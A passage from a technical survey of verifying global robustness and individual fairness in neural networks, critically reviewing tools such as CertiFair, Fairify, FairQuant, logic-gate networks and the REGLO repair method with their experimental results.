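| Aircraft | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 11 s |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Refuted, 11 s |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timed out | Proved, 11 s |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proved, 2.5 s | Proved, 7 s |

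The 2024 tool succeeded only on the bar-exam network. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or returned counterexamples, all ten of which were false. Athavale and colleagues blame the softmax approximation. They say the 2024 tool reached 15 ReLU units, although the 2024 paper mentions networks of up to 50 neurons. The experiments don't include VHAGaR, which had already handled a 540-neuron digit classifier, but only for specific changes such as blackening part of the image.

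The number of units poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The activity network is the largest of the four, but TwoSafe proved its properties in seconds without splitting, while the symmetric aircraft proof at κ = 0.6 took 168,798 splits. The aircraft network has six layers, and approximation errors build up from layer to layer. The activity network's training also penalised large weights, which other researchers have found makes networks easier to verify. The penalty might help less with a deep network.

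The refuted case produced two inputs within 0.01 of each other that the activity network assigns to different classes, each with confidence above 0.6. The same pair refutes the asymmetric property, which the tool ran out of memory trying to check. The pair also shows that the symmetric proof for δ = 0.001 at κ = 0.6 isn't vacuous, since at least two classes reach that confidence.

The aircraft proofs have no such reassurance, and they also cover only a small region. On a scale from −1 to 1, three of the five inputs are confined to ranges of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05.

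The activity proofs cover the whole input box, but only for tiny changes. Each sensor reading can range from −1 to 1, so δ = 0.001 is 0.05% of its range and δ = 0.01 is 0.5%. The proofs don't establish whether real sensor noise stays within these limits.

The networks these verifiers can handle are still far smaller than those in wide use. If the activity network's 500 units form a single layer, it has about 284,000 weights. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25 million weights and computes around nine million ReLU values for each photograph. Large language models have billions of weights and rely on attention layers, which these verifiers weren't built for. SABRE solved problems for a network with 9,518 neurons, but only with a small X. Leino and colleagues' abstaining classifiers have global guarantees at larger sizes, but their method doesn't apply to networks already trained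 in the ordinary way.

### Sampling when a proof is out of reach

If a network is too large to verify, random sampling can give a weaker guarantee. Suppose we draw n random pairs of inputs at most δ apart, run the network on them and find no violation. With 95% confidence, the probability that a random pair violates the property is at most about 3/n. If the probability were higher, a sample without violations would occur less than 5% of the time, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about e⁻³, or 0.05. With 10,000 pairs, this bound is 0.03%. The size of the network affects only how long each run takes.

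Random changes usually move the output much less than the worst-case change does, though. For example, if a network adds up 561 features and each can change by up to δ, the worst change moves the output by 561δ. If each feature instead changes by a random amount between −δ and δ, the output typically moves by about 14δ, and fewer than one change in 10,000 moves it by a tenth of the worst case or more. A sample of random pairs could easily make this network look ten times as stable as it is.

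Mu and Lim's *Get Global Guarantees* avoids this problem by considering a probability in which only the input is random and the change is still the worst possible. If a local verifier certified all of 1,000 random inputs, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of inputs from the same source would not be certified. If we used an attack instead and it never succeeded on those 1,000 inputs, we could conclude with the same confidence only that this particular attack succeeds on at most 0.3% of inputs.

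When the verifier is too slow even for single inputs, we can sample the neighbours of each input too and tolerate a small share of errors. If the network classifies 299 random neighbours correctly, we can be 95% confident that it misclassifies fewer than 1% of all the neighbours, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. But for an image with 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, this bound still allows nearly 10¹⁹⁸ adversarial examples.

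Sampling cannot rule out rare counterexamples. A lender's network might take ten features between 0 and 1 and give every applicant a score of 0, except that the score rises steeply to 1 when all ten features are above 0.9. That corner fills one ten-billionth of the input space. A million applicants drawn uniformly at random would miss it with a probability of 99.99%, and a gradient-based attack that started anywhere else would find a gradient of zero, which gives it no direction to move in. Lowering the upper bound on the violation rate to one in a billion would take about three billion samples without a violation. Even that bound would give little assurance against an applicant who knew where the corner was and adjusted an application to reach it.

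## How is individual fairness proved or refuted?

A fairness verifier also compares two copies of a network, but their inputs differ only in one or two sensitive features, each of which can take any valid value. These differences make some parts of the problem easier and others harder.

### Few features, large changes

Suppose the only sensitive feature is gender, coded as 0 or 1. A verifier can set it to 0 in one copy of the network and to 1 in the other. Both copies receive the same values for all other features, so the product network has no more free inputs than the original.

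In the toy network f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), let x₁ range from 0 to 1 and let x₂ be a sensitive feature that is either 0 or 1. If x₂ = 0, neither unit receives a negative input, so the output is 2x₁. If x₂ = 1, the second unit always outputs 0, so the network's output is x₁ + 1. No unit is unstable in either copy of the network, so the verifier needs no approximation.

A feature with k values needs k copies of the network. If the property concerns classes, the verifier only has to compare each copy with the first, because copies that all agree with the first also agree with each other. With several sensitive features, the numbers of values multiply, so two genders, five ethnic groups and 80 ages need 800 copies.

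When the sensitive feature has too many values to list, the verifier has to treat it as a range, and the methods for small changes become less useful. These methods track the difference between the two copies at each unit. If this difference can lie anywhere between −r and r before an unstable ReLU, the usual straight-line bounds leave an uncertainty of r after it. That is negligible for changes of 0.001. But if age can go from its minimum to its maximum, r may be as large as the range of the unit itself, and the uncertainties build up from layer to layer. This may partly explain why Fu and colleagues' bound on the effect of age was nearly ten times the change their attack found.

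### A robustness verifier on a fairness problem

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) report in *FairQuant* that α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier for local robustness, is not effective at certifying fairness. A local robustness verifier tries to prove that a network assigns the same class to all inputs in a region. If the region contains every possible applicant, only a network that gives everyone the same answer can pass.

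Kim and colleagues also gave α,β-CROWN a product network, with one copy for each group, and it found counterexamples within seconds. A counterexample is a correct and complete answer to the yes-or-no question, so I would not call this a failure to decide fairness. They complain that the tool stops there, so its user doesn't learn whether the network treats one applicant in a billion unfairly or half of them. All 32 networks in their main experiments have counterexamples, so the experiments don't show how well any tool can prove that a fair network is fair.

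This is why programs for fairness usually divide the input set into parts and give a result for each part.

### One check for each combination of categories

CertiFair, the program by Khedr and Shoukry, adds an output to the product network that is 1 if the two copies predict different classes and 0 if they agree. To apply the exact rule, the user sets the tolerance δᵢ to the full range for sensitive features and to 0 for all others. (The paper's formula for counterexamples requires each difference to be strictly less than δᵢ. With δᵢ = 0 this would exclude every pair, so every network would pass. The definition of similarity correctly uses "at most".)

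CertiFair then makes one part for each combination of categories, such as "married, self-employed, university degree", and lets the numerical features vary within it. It passes each part to PeregriNN, an existing verifier, which starts by replacing every unstable ReLU with the usual straight-edged region. If no pair of similar inputs can get different classes even in this approximation, the part is fair. Otherwise, PeregriNN refines the approximation until it finds a real counterexample or rules one out. The method is sound and complete, so every part gets an answer given enough time. Khedr and Shoukry call the running times on common datasets very reasonable, but they warn that the number of parts grows exponentially. Ten features with four categories each would give more than a million parts.

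They define certified global fairness as the percentage of parts without a counterexample. They used four datasets: Adult, German credit, law students, and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. One experiment on Adult compared this percentage with the share of individual people around whom a network was certifiably fair. It used four networks, each trained to be fair around the people in the training data, and allowed numerical features to differ slightly:

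| Tolerance | Certified around individuals | Certified combinations of categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100.00% | 65.98% |
| 0.05 | 81.42% | 6.40% |
| 0.07 | 100.00% | 57.39% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 66.35% |

A network can pass the check around every person tested and still have counterexamples in a third of the combinations. However, the two percentages measure different things. A single counterexample makes a whole combination fail, and a combination that describes nobody in the data counts as much as a common one.

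If every numerical feature has a tolerance above zero, a chain of small steps links all the people who share a combination of categories. A combination can then pass in the right-hand column only if the network gives everyone in it the same class. In about two thirds of the combinations, the network in the last row must therefore ignore age, working hours and every other number. Athavale and colleagues criticised CertiFair for this in 2024. The criticism doesn't apply to the exact rule, which lets the class change with a non-sensitive number such as working hours.

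### Removing units that never switch on

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas, to search for two people who differ in a sensitive feature, agree in all the others and get final scores with opposite signs. The networks have only two classes, so the sign of the score determines the class, and the solver doesn't have to handle the sigmoid function.

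Given 30 hours per network, Z3 alone decided only one of 25. Dividing the input set into parts didn't help by itself, because each part still involved the whole network. But within a small part many units never switch on, and Fairify removes them:

1. It cuts each feature with a wide range into pieces and combines one piece from each feature into a part. By default, this gives 510 parts for a bank-marketing dataset, 201 for German credit and 16,000 for Adult. Fairify checks them in random order.
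2. In each part, it computes an upper bound on the input to every ReLU, using the largest possible values where the weights are positive and the smallest where they are negative. If the bound is at most 0, the unit always outputs 0 and Fairify deletes it. For example, a unit that computes max(0, income − 0.8) does nothing in a part where no income exceeds 0.5. Z3 then checks the remaining units one at a time.
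3. Z3 has 100 seconds to decide the fairness of the smaller network.
4. If it doesn't finish, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and deletes further units that never switched on and probably never will. Z3 then has another 100 seconds.

Steps 1 to 3 preserve the network's behaviour within the part, but step 4 may not, because a unit that stays off for 1,000 random inputs can switch on for another. A proof after step 4 applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest using the reduced network instead of the original and report that it was no less accurate. But each part has its own reduced network, so a lender would have to use the right one for each applicant.

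Fairify was tested on networks with up to 300 hidden units, many of them from Kaggle, a website where people share machine-learning code. With a limit of 30 minutes per network, it refuted the fairness of 19 networks and left 6 undecided. With an hour and smaller parts of the input space, it refuted 3 more, but it didn't prove any network fair in either setting.

For one bank-marketing network with 18 hidden units, Fairify settled all 510 parts of the input space, proving the network fair on 354 and finding a counterexample in each of the other 156. On the Adult dataset, it never settled more than 5% of the parts within the 30-minute limit.

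Biswas and Rajan also changed the property in two ways. In some tests, similar people could also differ in a further feature, such as marital status, which is one way to deal with a proxy. Other tests covered only part of the population, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. Each network went through four of these tests. Each time, Fairify refuted fairness for 21 or 22 of the 25 networks and again proved none fair.

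One of the paper's counterexample pairs is two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. The paper attributes the different predictions to race, but in the dataset's usual order of features the two people differ in sex. The pair refutes fairness for the whole input box, but a bank or an employer might reasonably ask how often the network will process data about such people.

### Measuring how much of the input set is fair

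FairQuant computes what share of the input set is provably fair. For each part, it bounds the network's score once for each group. It keeps these bounds as expressions in the inputs for as long as it can, because converting them to plain numbers in every layer would make them looser. There are then three possible results:

- If the scores for both groups are always on the same side of the cut-off, the whole part is certified fair.
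- If they are always on opposite sides, the whole part is certified unfair, so changing the sensitive feature would change the decision for everyone in it.
- Otherwise, FairQuant cuts the part in half and checks both halves.

FairQuant cuts the feature with the largest product of two numbers: the width of the feature's range and a bound on how strongly the score responds to that feature. It stops after 20 cuts. From the fifteenth cut onwards, it also tries up to ten random people in the part. If changing the sensitive feature alters the decision for any of them, FairQuant stops cutting and leaves the part undecided.

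Suppose a lender uses the toy network and accepts applicants who score at least 1, and x₂ is again a sensitive feature that is either 0 or 1. The score is 2x₁ when x₂ = 0 and x₁ + 1 when x₂ = 1. Over the whole range of x₁, the first score runs from 0 to 2 and the second from 1 to 2, so the result is undecided. After a cut at x₁ = 0.5, both scores are at least 1 throughout the upper half, so that half is certified fair. The lower half is undecided because it includes the point 0.5, where the lender accepts both applicants. Cutting it again leaves the part from 0 to 0.25, where the lender rejects all applicants with x₂ = 0 and accepts all those with x₂ = 1, so this part is certified unfair. Each further cut halves the undecided part. If x₁ is uniformly distributed, the result approaches 50% fair and 50% unfair, with less than 0.1% undecided after ten cuts.

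The approximation errors are more visible in Kim and colleagues' example, a small network that makes hiring decisions based on interview score (1 to 5), years of experience (0 to 5) and gender. There are 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. Two cuts are enough to certify the 18 pairs with interview scores of 3 or more, or 60%. Checking the other 12 by hand shows that 6 are fair and 6 are unfair. In each unfair pair, the network accepts the woman and rejects the man. The true share of fair pairs is therefore 80%. The certified share can never exceed the true share, and here it is 20 percentage points lower.

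In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with Fairify on the same 25 networks and on seven others that they trained on COMPAS. Every sensitive feature had two values, such as white and non-white, so two sets of bounds were enough. The limit was 30 minutes per network:

| Data | Sensitive feature | Networks | Hidden units | Fairify: certified fair | FairQuant: certified fair | FairQuant: undecided | FairQuant: time |
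|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Age | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 4–16% | 0.4–71 s |
| German credit | Age | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0.2–67% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult | Gender | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 9–81% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| COMPAS | Race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 0% | 0.01–101 s |

FairQuant is better than Fairify at proving and refuting individual fairness. It certified more than Fairify for every network, usually in a small fraction of the time, and found counterexamples for all 32 networks, while Fairify found them for 20.

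The COMPAS results are less impressive than the network sizes suggest, though, because the input set is small. The largest of these networks has 10,000 hidden units, far more than any network in the other rows. But in all seven, each counterexample accounts for about 0.16% of the input set, so the set contains only about 624 pairs of people. Checking both people in every pair would require about 1,250 runs of the network, which should take a few seconds even for the largest one and would give an exact answer. FairQuant needed 101 seconds. Enumeration is impossible for German credit, where the input set contains 435 trillion people, and the largest network there had 124 hidden units.

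On the other three datasets, FairQuant certified almost nothing as unfair, although it found thousands of counterexamples. This is because its stopping rule leaves a part undecided once a randomly sampled person in it is found to be treated unfairly. The undecided share, which was 81% for one Adult network with 128 hidden units, could therefore be mostly fair or mostly unfair.

A high certified share can also be a sign that a network hardly distinguishes between people. The two German credit networks with the highest shares, 99.65% and 99.80%, are also the two least accurate. Their accuracies are 70.7% and 69.3%, while calling every applicant a good risk would be right about 70% of the time. However, an accurate network can also have a high share. One Adult network has an accuracy of 85.2%, the best in its group, and a certified share of 90.7%.

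### A share of the box is not a share of applicants

These percentages treat all points in the input set as equally likely. In the toy example, half of the possible values of x₁ are fair. But if 90% of actual applicants have x₁ above 0.5, changing x₂ would alter the decision for only 10% of them, and if most have x₁ below 0.5, it would alter most decisions.

A network could be fair in most of the input box but unfair to many of the people it assesses. In the Adult dataset, more than nine in ten people report no capital gains, but nearly every point in a box that includes this feature represents someone who has some. A network might predict a high income for anyone with large capital gains, regardless of gender, but still treat men and women differently when they have none.

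Kim and colleagues say that their method easily extends to other distributions. It does if the features are independent, because the probability of a part is then the product of the probabilities for each feature. Real features such as age, marital status and income are not independent, and estimating the joint distribution of 20 features from 1,000 people is hard. It may be simpler to keep the list of certified parts and count how many real applicants fall into them. The count would depend on the sample, but the proof would still hold for each person in a certified part.

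Even the share of real applicants affected may not show which applicants they are. In the toy example, the unfair half includes every applicant the lender rejects.

### Fairness for confident predictions

Athavale and colleagues take a different approach in their 2024 paper. Instead of dividing up the input set, they require fairness only where the network's confidence is above κ, and test this with the same extension of Marabou that they use for robustness:

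| Network | Sensitive feature | κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 s |
| German credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Refuted | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Refuted | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample reported | 26 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 min |

The German credit network has only two classes, so the two proofs at κ = 0.5 cover practically everyone in the input set. This is much stronger than FairQuant's result for its five German credit networks, all of which have counterexamples for age. But Athavale and colleagues used a different network, which was 71% accurate and may be fair mainly because it makes little use of any feature.

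The COMPAS network has three classes, so the tool must approximate softmax, and its counterexamples may not be real. When Athavale and colleagues ran the network on the pair reported for κ = 0.99, the actual confidence was 0.969. So the network is unfair for thresholds below 0.969 and fair from 0.999 upwards, but whether it is fair in between is unknown. For gender, they report counterexamples at every confidence value.

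A guarantee at 0.999 confidence covers a defendant only if softmax gives one class at least 999 times the probability of the other two combined. The network is right 74% of the time, so if its confidence is at all realistic, it should rarely reach that level, and possibly never does. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, point out that the 2024 paper didn't check whether any input reaches the threshold. If none does, the proof, which took nearly three hours, covers no one. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores, and shrinking them all would lower it without changing any decision.

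The counterexample is more useful because it shows that changing a defendant's ethnicity can alter the network's prediction even when the network is 96.9% confident. A court that acts on the predicted class would have good reason to care about such changes, and the guarantee at 0.999 does not rule them out.

### Networks built from logic gates

Kresse and colleagues avoid the softmax approximation by using a network of logic gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. The connections between gates are random and stay fixed. Training chooses one of the 16 possible two-input operations, such as AND or XOR, for each gate.

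The inputs have to be bits too. Categorical features are one-hot encoded, and each numerical feature falls into one of up to 20 buckets. A value in the third of five buckets might become 11100. Neighbouring buckets differ in one bit, so the number of differing bits measures the distance. Each class has its own block of output gates, and its score is the number of ones in that block. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and its confidence is that score divided by the total number of ones across all blocks. If one class has 90 ones and the other has 30, the confidence is 0.75.

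A single formula covers fairness and robustness. If the network's confidence at x is above κ, every similar input x′ must get the same class as x. As in the 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues, the formula is asymmetric because the confidence condition applies only to x.

For fairness, two inputs are "similar" if their sensitive features differ, their other categorical features are equal, and their other numerical features are at most ε buckets apart. This ε limits the inputs, so it corresponds to δ in the norm-bounded property. Robustness is the special case with no sensitive features, where all categorical features must be equal and each numerical feature can differ by up to ε buckets.

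Kissat, a solver for formulas made of true-or-false variables, searches for a pair of inputs that violates the property. It handles the gates and the confidence exactly, so its counterexamples are real. Logic gates also don't round their results, which removes one possible mismatch between a proof and the deployed network.

Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each on German credit, Adult, law students, COMPAS, and a version of Adult with five income brackets. To test fairness, they set ε to 0, so only a sensitive feature could vary, and searched for the lowest safe κ to within 0.05. With a limit of eight hours, they found it for gender and ethnicity in every network except most of the German credit ones with more than 100 gates per layer. One of the smallest German credit networks was fair with respect to age at every threshold. They also confirmed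 that some input reaches each fairness threshold, so each proof applies to at least one input.

The robustness thresholds didn't always pass that check. On the Adult dataset, when numerical features could move by four or five buckets, no input reached the threshold at which the network became robust. Four buckets can be a fifth of a feature's range, so we would expect roughly this from the chain argument. On the version with five income brackets, some networks had inputs above the threshold.

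The buckets also change what the property means. Two people with slightly different incomes have the same income input if they are in the same bucket, but are one bucket apart if a boundary falls between them. Two people whose incomes differ by almost two bucket widths can also be one bucket apart.

Confidence also has a different meaning here, so a κ of 0.9 isn't comparable with a κ of 0.9 for softmax. If only one output gate produces a 1, the confidence in that gate's class is 100%.

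Accuracy seems to drop only slightly. The larger Adult networks were about 83% accurate using seven features, while the best ReLU networks in the Fairify tests reached 85% with thirteen. But a lender that already has a ReLU network can't check it with this method and would have to train a new network made of gates.

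## Can a network be changed so that it satisfies the property?

Verifying a trained network often ends with a counterexample or no answer, so its owner may need a different network. It is hard to satisfy the property and keep the network accurate, though a constant network satisfies every version of the property. A network without sensitive inputs satisfies the feature-change form of fairness, but there is no single input to delete when the network has to withstand small changes to all its inputs.

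Fu and colleagues use a program called REGLO to repair networks that have already been trained. It changes only the weights of the last layer and needs no training data, which someone who bought the network may not have. It finds regions where the output changes too fast, computes the smallest weight change that fixes them, and repeats until it finds no more such regions.

### Why a counterexample needs a steep slope

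Suppose x and x + Δx form a counterexample pair, so their outputs differ by more than ε. Let g(t) = f(x + tΔx) be the network's output along the straight line between them, with t running from 0 to 1. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the interval [0, 1] splits into finitely many pieces on which g is linear, and the lengths of these pieces add up to 1.

If the output changed by at most ε times the length on every piece, the total change would be at most ε. So on at least one piece, the output changes by more than ε times the length, which means that g changes at a rate greater than ε. That rate is the gradient ∇f at a point x′ on the piece, applied to Δx. Therefore

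ε < ‖∇f(x′)·Δx‖ ≤ ‖∇f(x′)‖ · ‖Δx‖, and so ‖∇f(x′)‖ > ε/‖Δx‖ ≥ ε/δ.

Fu and colleagues' own theorem uses the weaker threshold ε/(2δ).

A network with no steep slopes satisfies the property, but a network with steep slopes may satisfy it too, because a steep slope can be short, as in the zigzag example.

For the toy network f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) with the ℓ2 norm, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.15, the threshold ε/δ is 1.5. Where x₁ > x₂, the gradient is (2, 0), with length 2, so this region could contain a violation, and in fact it does contain one. Where x₁ < x₂, the gradient is (1, 1), with length 1.41, so no violation can lie entirely inside this region. With the weaker threshold of 0.75, REGLO would treat both regions as suspect.

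For fairness, only the slope with respect to the sensitive features matters. But these features can change a lot, so the threshold for that slope is low. If age runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, every region where the score's slope with respect to age is above 0.01 is suspect. In a trained network, most regions could easily be suspect.

### Searching the linear regions

Within a linear region, each ReLU unit is either always on or always off, so the gradient is constant. REGLO can therefore search over regions instead of points. It formulates the search as a mixed-integer program, with a 0-or-1 variable for each unit, and finds the on/off pattern with the largest gradient among those that inputs in X can produce. It records that region, adds a constraint that excludes its pattern, and solves the program again. The search ends when the largest remaining gradient is at most the threshold.

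The steep point lies between the two inputs, so if x + Δx is outside X, the steep point may be too. Searching only within X could miss it. Extending the search by δ in every direction would prevent this.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so for large networks Fu and colleagues instead sample points at random, keep those with large gradients, and repair a ball of radius δ/2 around each. This search is no longer guaranteed to find every steep region.

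### The smallest change to the last layer

Changing the last layer never switches a hidden unit on or off, so the linear regions stay where they are, whereas changing an earlier layer could move them and create new ones.

Let θ be the last layer's weights, and let Δz be the difference between the last hidden layer's values at x and x + Δx. The layer's constants cancel, so the outputs differ by θΔz. The verifier ITNE supplies a set Zᵢ that contains every Δz possible for inputs x in repair area i. REGLO then solves

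minimise ‖Δθ‖ such that ‖(θ + Δθ)Δz‖ ≤ ε for every Δz in Zᵢ and every area i.

This problem is convex. If two weight changes satisfy the limit, so does any weighted average of them, because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms. A solver therefore can't get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

In the toy network, the last layer adds the two units with weights (1, 1). If we change these to (a, b), the gradient where x₁ > x₂ becomes (a + b, a − b), which has length √(2a² + 2b²). This length must be at most 1.5, so a² + b² can be at most 1.125. The closest weights to (1, 1) that meet this limit are (0.75, 0.75), so the repaired network is 0.75f.

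Suppose a lender accepts applicants with scores of at least 1. The repair lowers the score of the applicant (0.6, 0.2) from 1.2 to 0.9, so the lender would reject an applicant it previously accepted. Lowering the cut-off to 0.75 would restore every original decision, and the repaired network would still satisfy the property.

### What the theorem promises

Repairing some regions can make others steeper, so Fu and colleagues search again after each repair. They keep the constraints for all the earlier regions when they compute the next repair. The process ends because the number of regions is finite.

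REGLO is called complete because every round has a solution. That is true, but the proof uses the solution Δθ = −θ, which sets all the last layer's weights to zero, so the network gives every input the same output. REGLO is therefore guaranteed to find a repair, but not one that keeps the network accurate. Minimising ‖Δθ‖ favours small changes, but the theorem doesn't limit how large the smallest repair is.

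The soundness proof also has a gap. It concludes that the property holds outside the repaired regions because no other region is steep, but it overlooks input changes that start outside a repaired region and cross it. Suppose δ and ε are both 0.1, so the threshold ε/(2δ) is 0.5, and a network with one input has an output that rises by 0.075 within a very narrow region. On each side of that region, the output rises with a slope of 0.5 for a distance of 0.05 and is flat beyond that. A change of 0.1 that starts inside the narrow region moves the output by at most 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.1, so the region needs no repair. No other region is steeper than 0.5, so the search ends. Yet two inputs 0.1 apart, on opposite sides of the narrow region, can have outputs that differ by almost 0.125.

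Widening each repair area by δ/2 would close the gap. The steep point lies between two inputs that are at most δ apart, so one of them is always within δ/2 of it. (The balls that REGLO uses for sampled points already have this radius.)

Fu and colleagues also bound the side effects of a single round. Where the original network satisfied the property, the repaired one satisfies it with a limit of

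ε + 2L · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖X‖,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last and ‖X‖ is the size of the largest input. For the toy repair, this is 0.15 + 1.41 = 1.56, which is almost useless for a network whose outputs run from 0 to 2. A better bound is easy to get. The weight change acts only on Δz, which is at most Lδ, so it adds at most L‖Δθ‖δ. In the toy example that is 0.05, for a limit of 0.2.

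### What REGLO achieved on trained networks

In the experiments on German credit data and traffic signs, Fu and colleagues found steep points by random sampling instead of the full search, and repaired 30 areas. The theorem about the whole of X therefore doesn't apply to these networks, and only a verifier can show whether they have the property.

| Inputs | ε | Proved bound on ε* | Worst difference found | Both fell by a factor of | Accuracy |
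|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, all ages | 0.01 | 12.5 → 0.29 | 1.31 → 0.028 | 43 and 47 | 76.6% → 75.6% |
| Credit, up to 24 | 0.01 | 1.11 → 0.08 | 0.15 → 0.009 | 14 and 17 | 76.6% → 76.3% |
| Credit, 25 to 54 | 0.01 | 6.46 → 0.039 | 0.68 → 0.0053 | 166 and 128 | 76.6% → 69.3% |
| Credit, 55 to 64 | 0.01 | 2 → 0.057 | 0.24 → 0.0065 | 35 and 37 | 76.6% → 75.7% |
| Credit, 65 and over | 0.01 | 2.23 → 0.065 | 0.33 → 0.0101 | 34 and 33 | 76.6% → 75.7% |
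| Signs, class 0 | 0.5 | 232.3 → 7.6 | 5.6 → 0.2 | 31 and 28 | 98.1% → 97.4% |
| Signs, class 20 | 0.5 | 240.2 → 2.3 | 8.3 → 0.08 | 104 and 104 | 98.1% → 90.9% |
| Signs, class 40 | 0.5 | 246.4 → 4.1 | 6.4 → 0.1 | 60 and 64 | 98.1% → 96.0% |

The improvements are large, but the proved bound is above ε in every row, so none of the repaired networks is proved to satisfy the property. For all ages together, the worst difference found is 0.028, nearly three times ε, so the repaired network violates the property. The same results list 0.0% of sampled pairs as violations, though the true share can't be exactly zero. Rounding or the use of separate samples might explain the mismatch. The attack found no violation for the signs and the three younger age groups, so it is still unknown whether those networks satisfy the property.

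Accuracy on the credit data fell by one percentage point for all ages and by 7.3 points for ages 25 to 54, although the caption to the results gives the drop as less than 0.9%. The resulting 69.3% accuracy for ages 25 to 54 is about what a lender would get by calling every applicant a good risk.

Other methods did worse on these measures. Fine-tuning the credit network on counterexamples reduced the proved bound only to 9.0 and the worst difference to 0.7, while accuracy fell to 68.3%. For the signs, fine-tuning barely changed the proved bound. Adversarial training, which uses PGD examples from the start, reduced it to 54–64, with an accuracy of 91.5%. Applying REGLO afterwards reduced the bound to 4.5–9.2, but accuracy fell to 79.5–86.5%.

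The two factors in the table are very similar in most rows. A repair that mainly shrank the last layer's weights, as in the toy example, would produce this pattern, because shrinking them divides the upper and lower bounds by the same number. Other changes could also lower both bounds, so the similarity isn't proof. Publishing the range of the scores before and after each repair would help to settle whether the repairs mainly shrank these weights.

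The possibility matters because rescaling a classifier's scores doesn't change its decisions. If we divide the original credit network's last layer, including its constants, by 1,250, its proved bound drops from 12.5 to 0.01. The rescaled network provably satisfies the property REGLO was aiming for, but age would still affect the same applicants' decisions. So a small ε means little for a classifier unless its scores have a fixed scale. This trick wouldn't work for a network that predicts a price in dollars, because rescaling would change its predictions.

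### Training on counterexamples

Chen and colleagues enforce global properties while training their rule-based classifiers, using a method called "booster-fixer". The booster adds rules to improve accuracy, and the fixer removes violations of the properties. For example, a rule might add −1.99 to a web page's score if the page doesn't use WebAssembly and starts at most one background thread.

Suppose the score should never fall when a page starts more threads. A verifier finds two pages that both use WebAssembly, where the page with one thread scores higher than the page with three. If a rule with value R₁ applies to the first page and another with value R₂ applies to the second, the fixer adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂. It smooths the rules so that gradient descent can adjust them, trains for one pass over the data under this constraint, turns the smoothed rules back into exact ones, and calls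 the verifier again.

Another of their properties limits how much the score can change when an attacker changes a feature that is cheap to alter. It has the same form as feature-change fairness, with cheap features in place of sensitive ones. The fixer would then require |R₁ − R₂| ≤ c for a chosen limit c.

Rules suit this method because every page that satisfies the same conditions gets the same score, so one constraint fixes a whole family of pairs. In a neural network, the score varies within each linear region. A constraint on one pair may therefore leave its neighbours in violation, so REGLO constrains whole areas.

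If the verifier eventually finds no counterexample, the final classifier has the property for every possible input. If time runs out first, there is no guarantee. Chen and colleagues trained a spam-account detector that satisfied five properties at once. The share of spam accounts it caught was 5.4 percentage points lower than for a classifier without those properties, and its false positive rate was 0.1 percentage points higher.

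Fu and colleagues ran the booster-fixer code on the three security datasets and compared it with REGLO for the norm-bounded property:

| Data | Method | Property | Accuracy | Malicious cases caught | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | REGLO | Satisfied | 98.19% | 98.51% | 2.19% | 3.11 s |
| Cryptojacking | Booster-fixer | Satisfied | 98.10% | 98.40% | 2.20% | 139 min |
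| Spam accounts | REGLO | Satisfied | 93.08% | 94.64% | 9.19% | 3.5 min |
| Spam accounts | Booster-fixer | Not satisfied | 92.20% | 87.1% | 2.3% | Over 24 h |
| Spam links | REGLO | Satisfied | 98.60% | 98.95% | 1.4% | 8.7 min |
| Spam links | Booster-fixer | Satisfied | 96.50% | 99.40% | 5.80% | 130 min |

REGLO was much faster than the booster-fixer method and slightly more accurate. Fu and colleagues say that the booster-fixer method loses up to 7.54% in accuracy, but that figure is the difference in the share of spam accounts caught. Overall accuracy on that task differs by 0.88 points, and REGLO's network raises four times as many false alarms. The comparison also mixes two kinds of classifier, so it doesn't isolate the effect of repair. The results on these small networks, which have 7 to 25 inputs, are the best evidence that REGLO can make a network satisfy the property.

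### CertiFair's two penalties

Khedr and Shoukry include fairness in the quantity that training minimises. CertiFair, whose verifier checks combinations of categories, offers two penalties for this.

For each person in the training data, the local penalty is an upper bound on the network's error for anyone similar to that person. The error is measured against the original person's correct answer. Training minimises (1 − λ) times the ordinary error plus λ times this bound. Training can therefore leave out people who don't resemble anyone in the data.

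The global penalty aims to reduce the largest difference |f(x) − f(x′)| between the network's outputs for two similar people in the input set. This is hard to compute, so Khedr and Shoukry replace it with an upper bound on the difference between any two people, similar or not. In effect, the penalty limits the range of the network's outputs without considering which people are similar.

Suppose the inputs (x₁, x₂) lie in the unit square and x₂ is the sensitive feature. The network 2x₁ is perfectly fair because it ignores x₂, but its outputs range from 0 to 2, so its penalty is at least 2. The network 0.5x₂ depends only on x₂, yet its penalty can be as low as 0.5. Khedr and Shoukry correctly prove that a network satisfies the fairness property if the bound reaches zero, but such a network gives everyone the same output.

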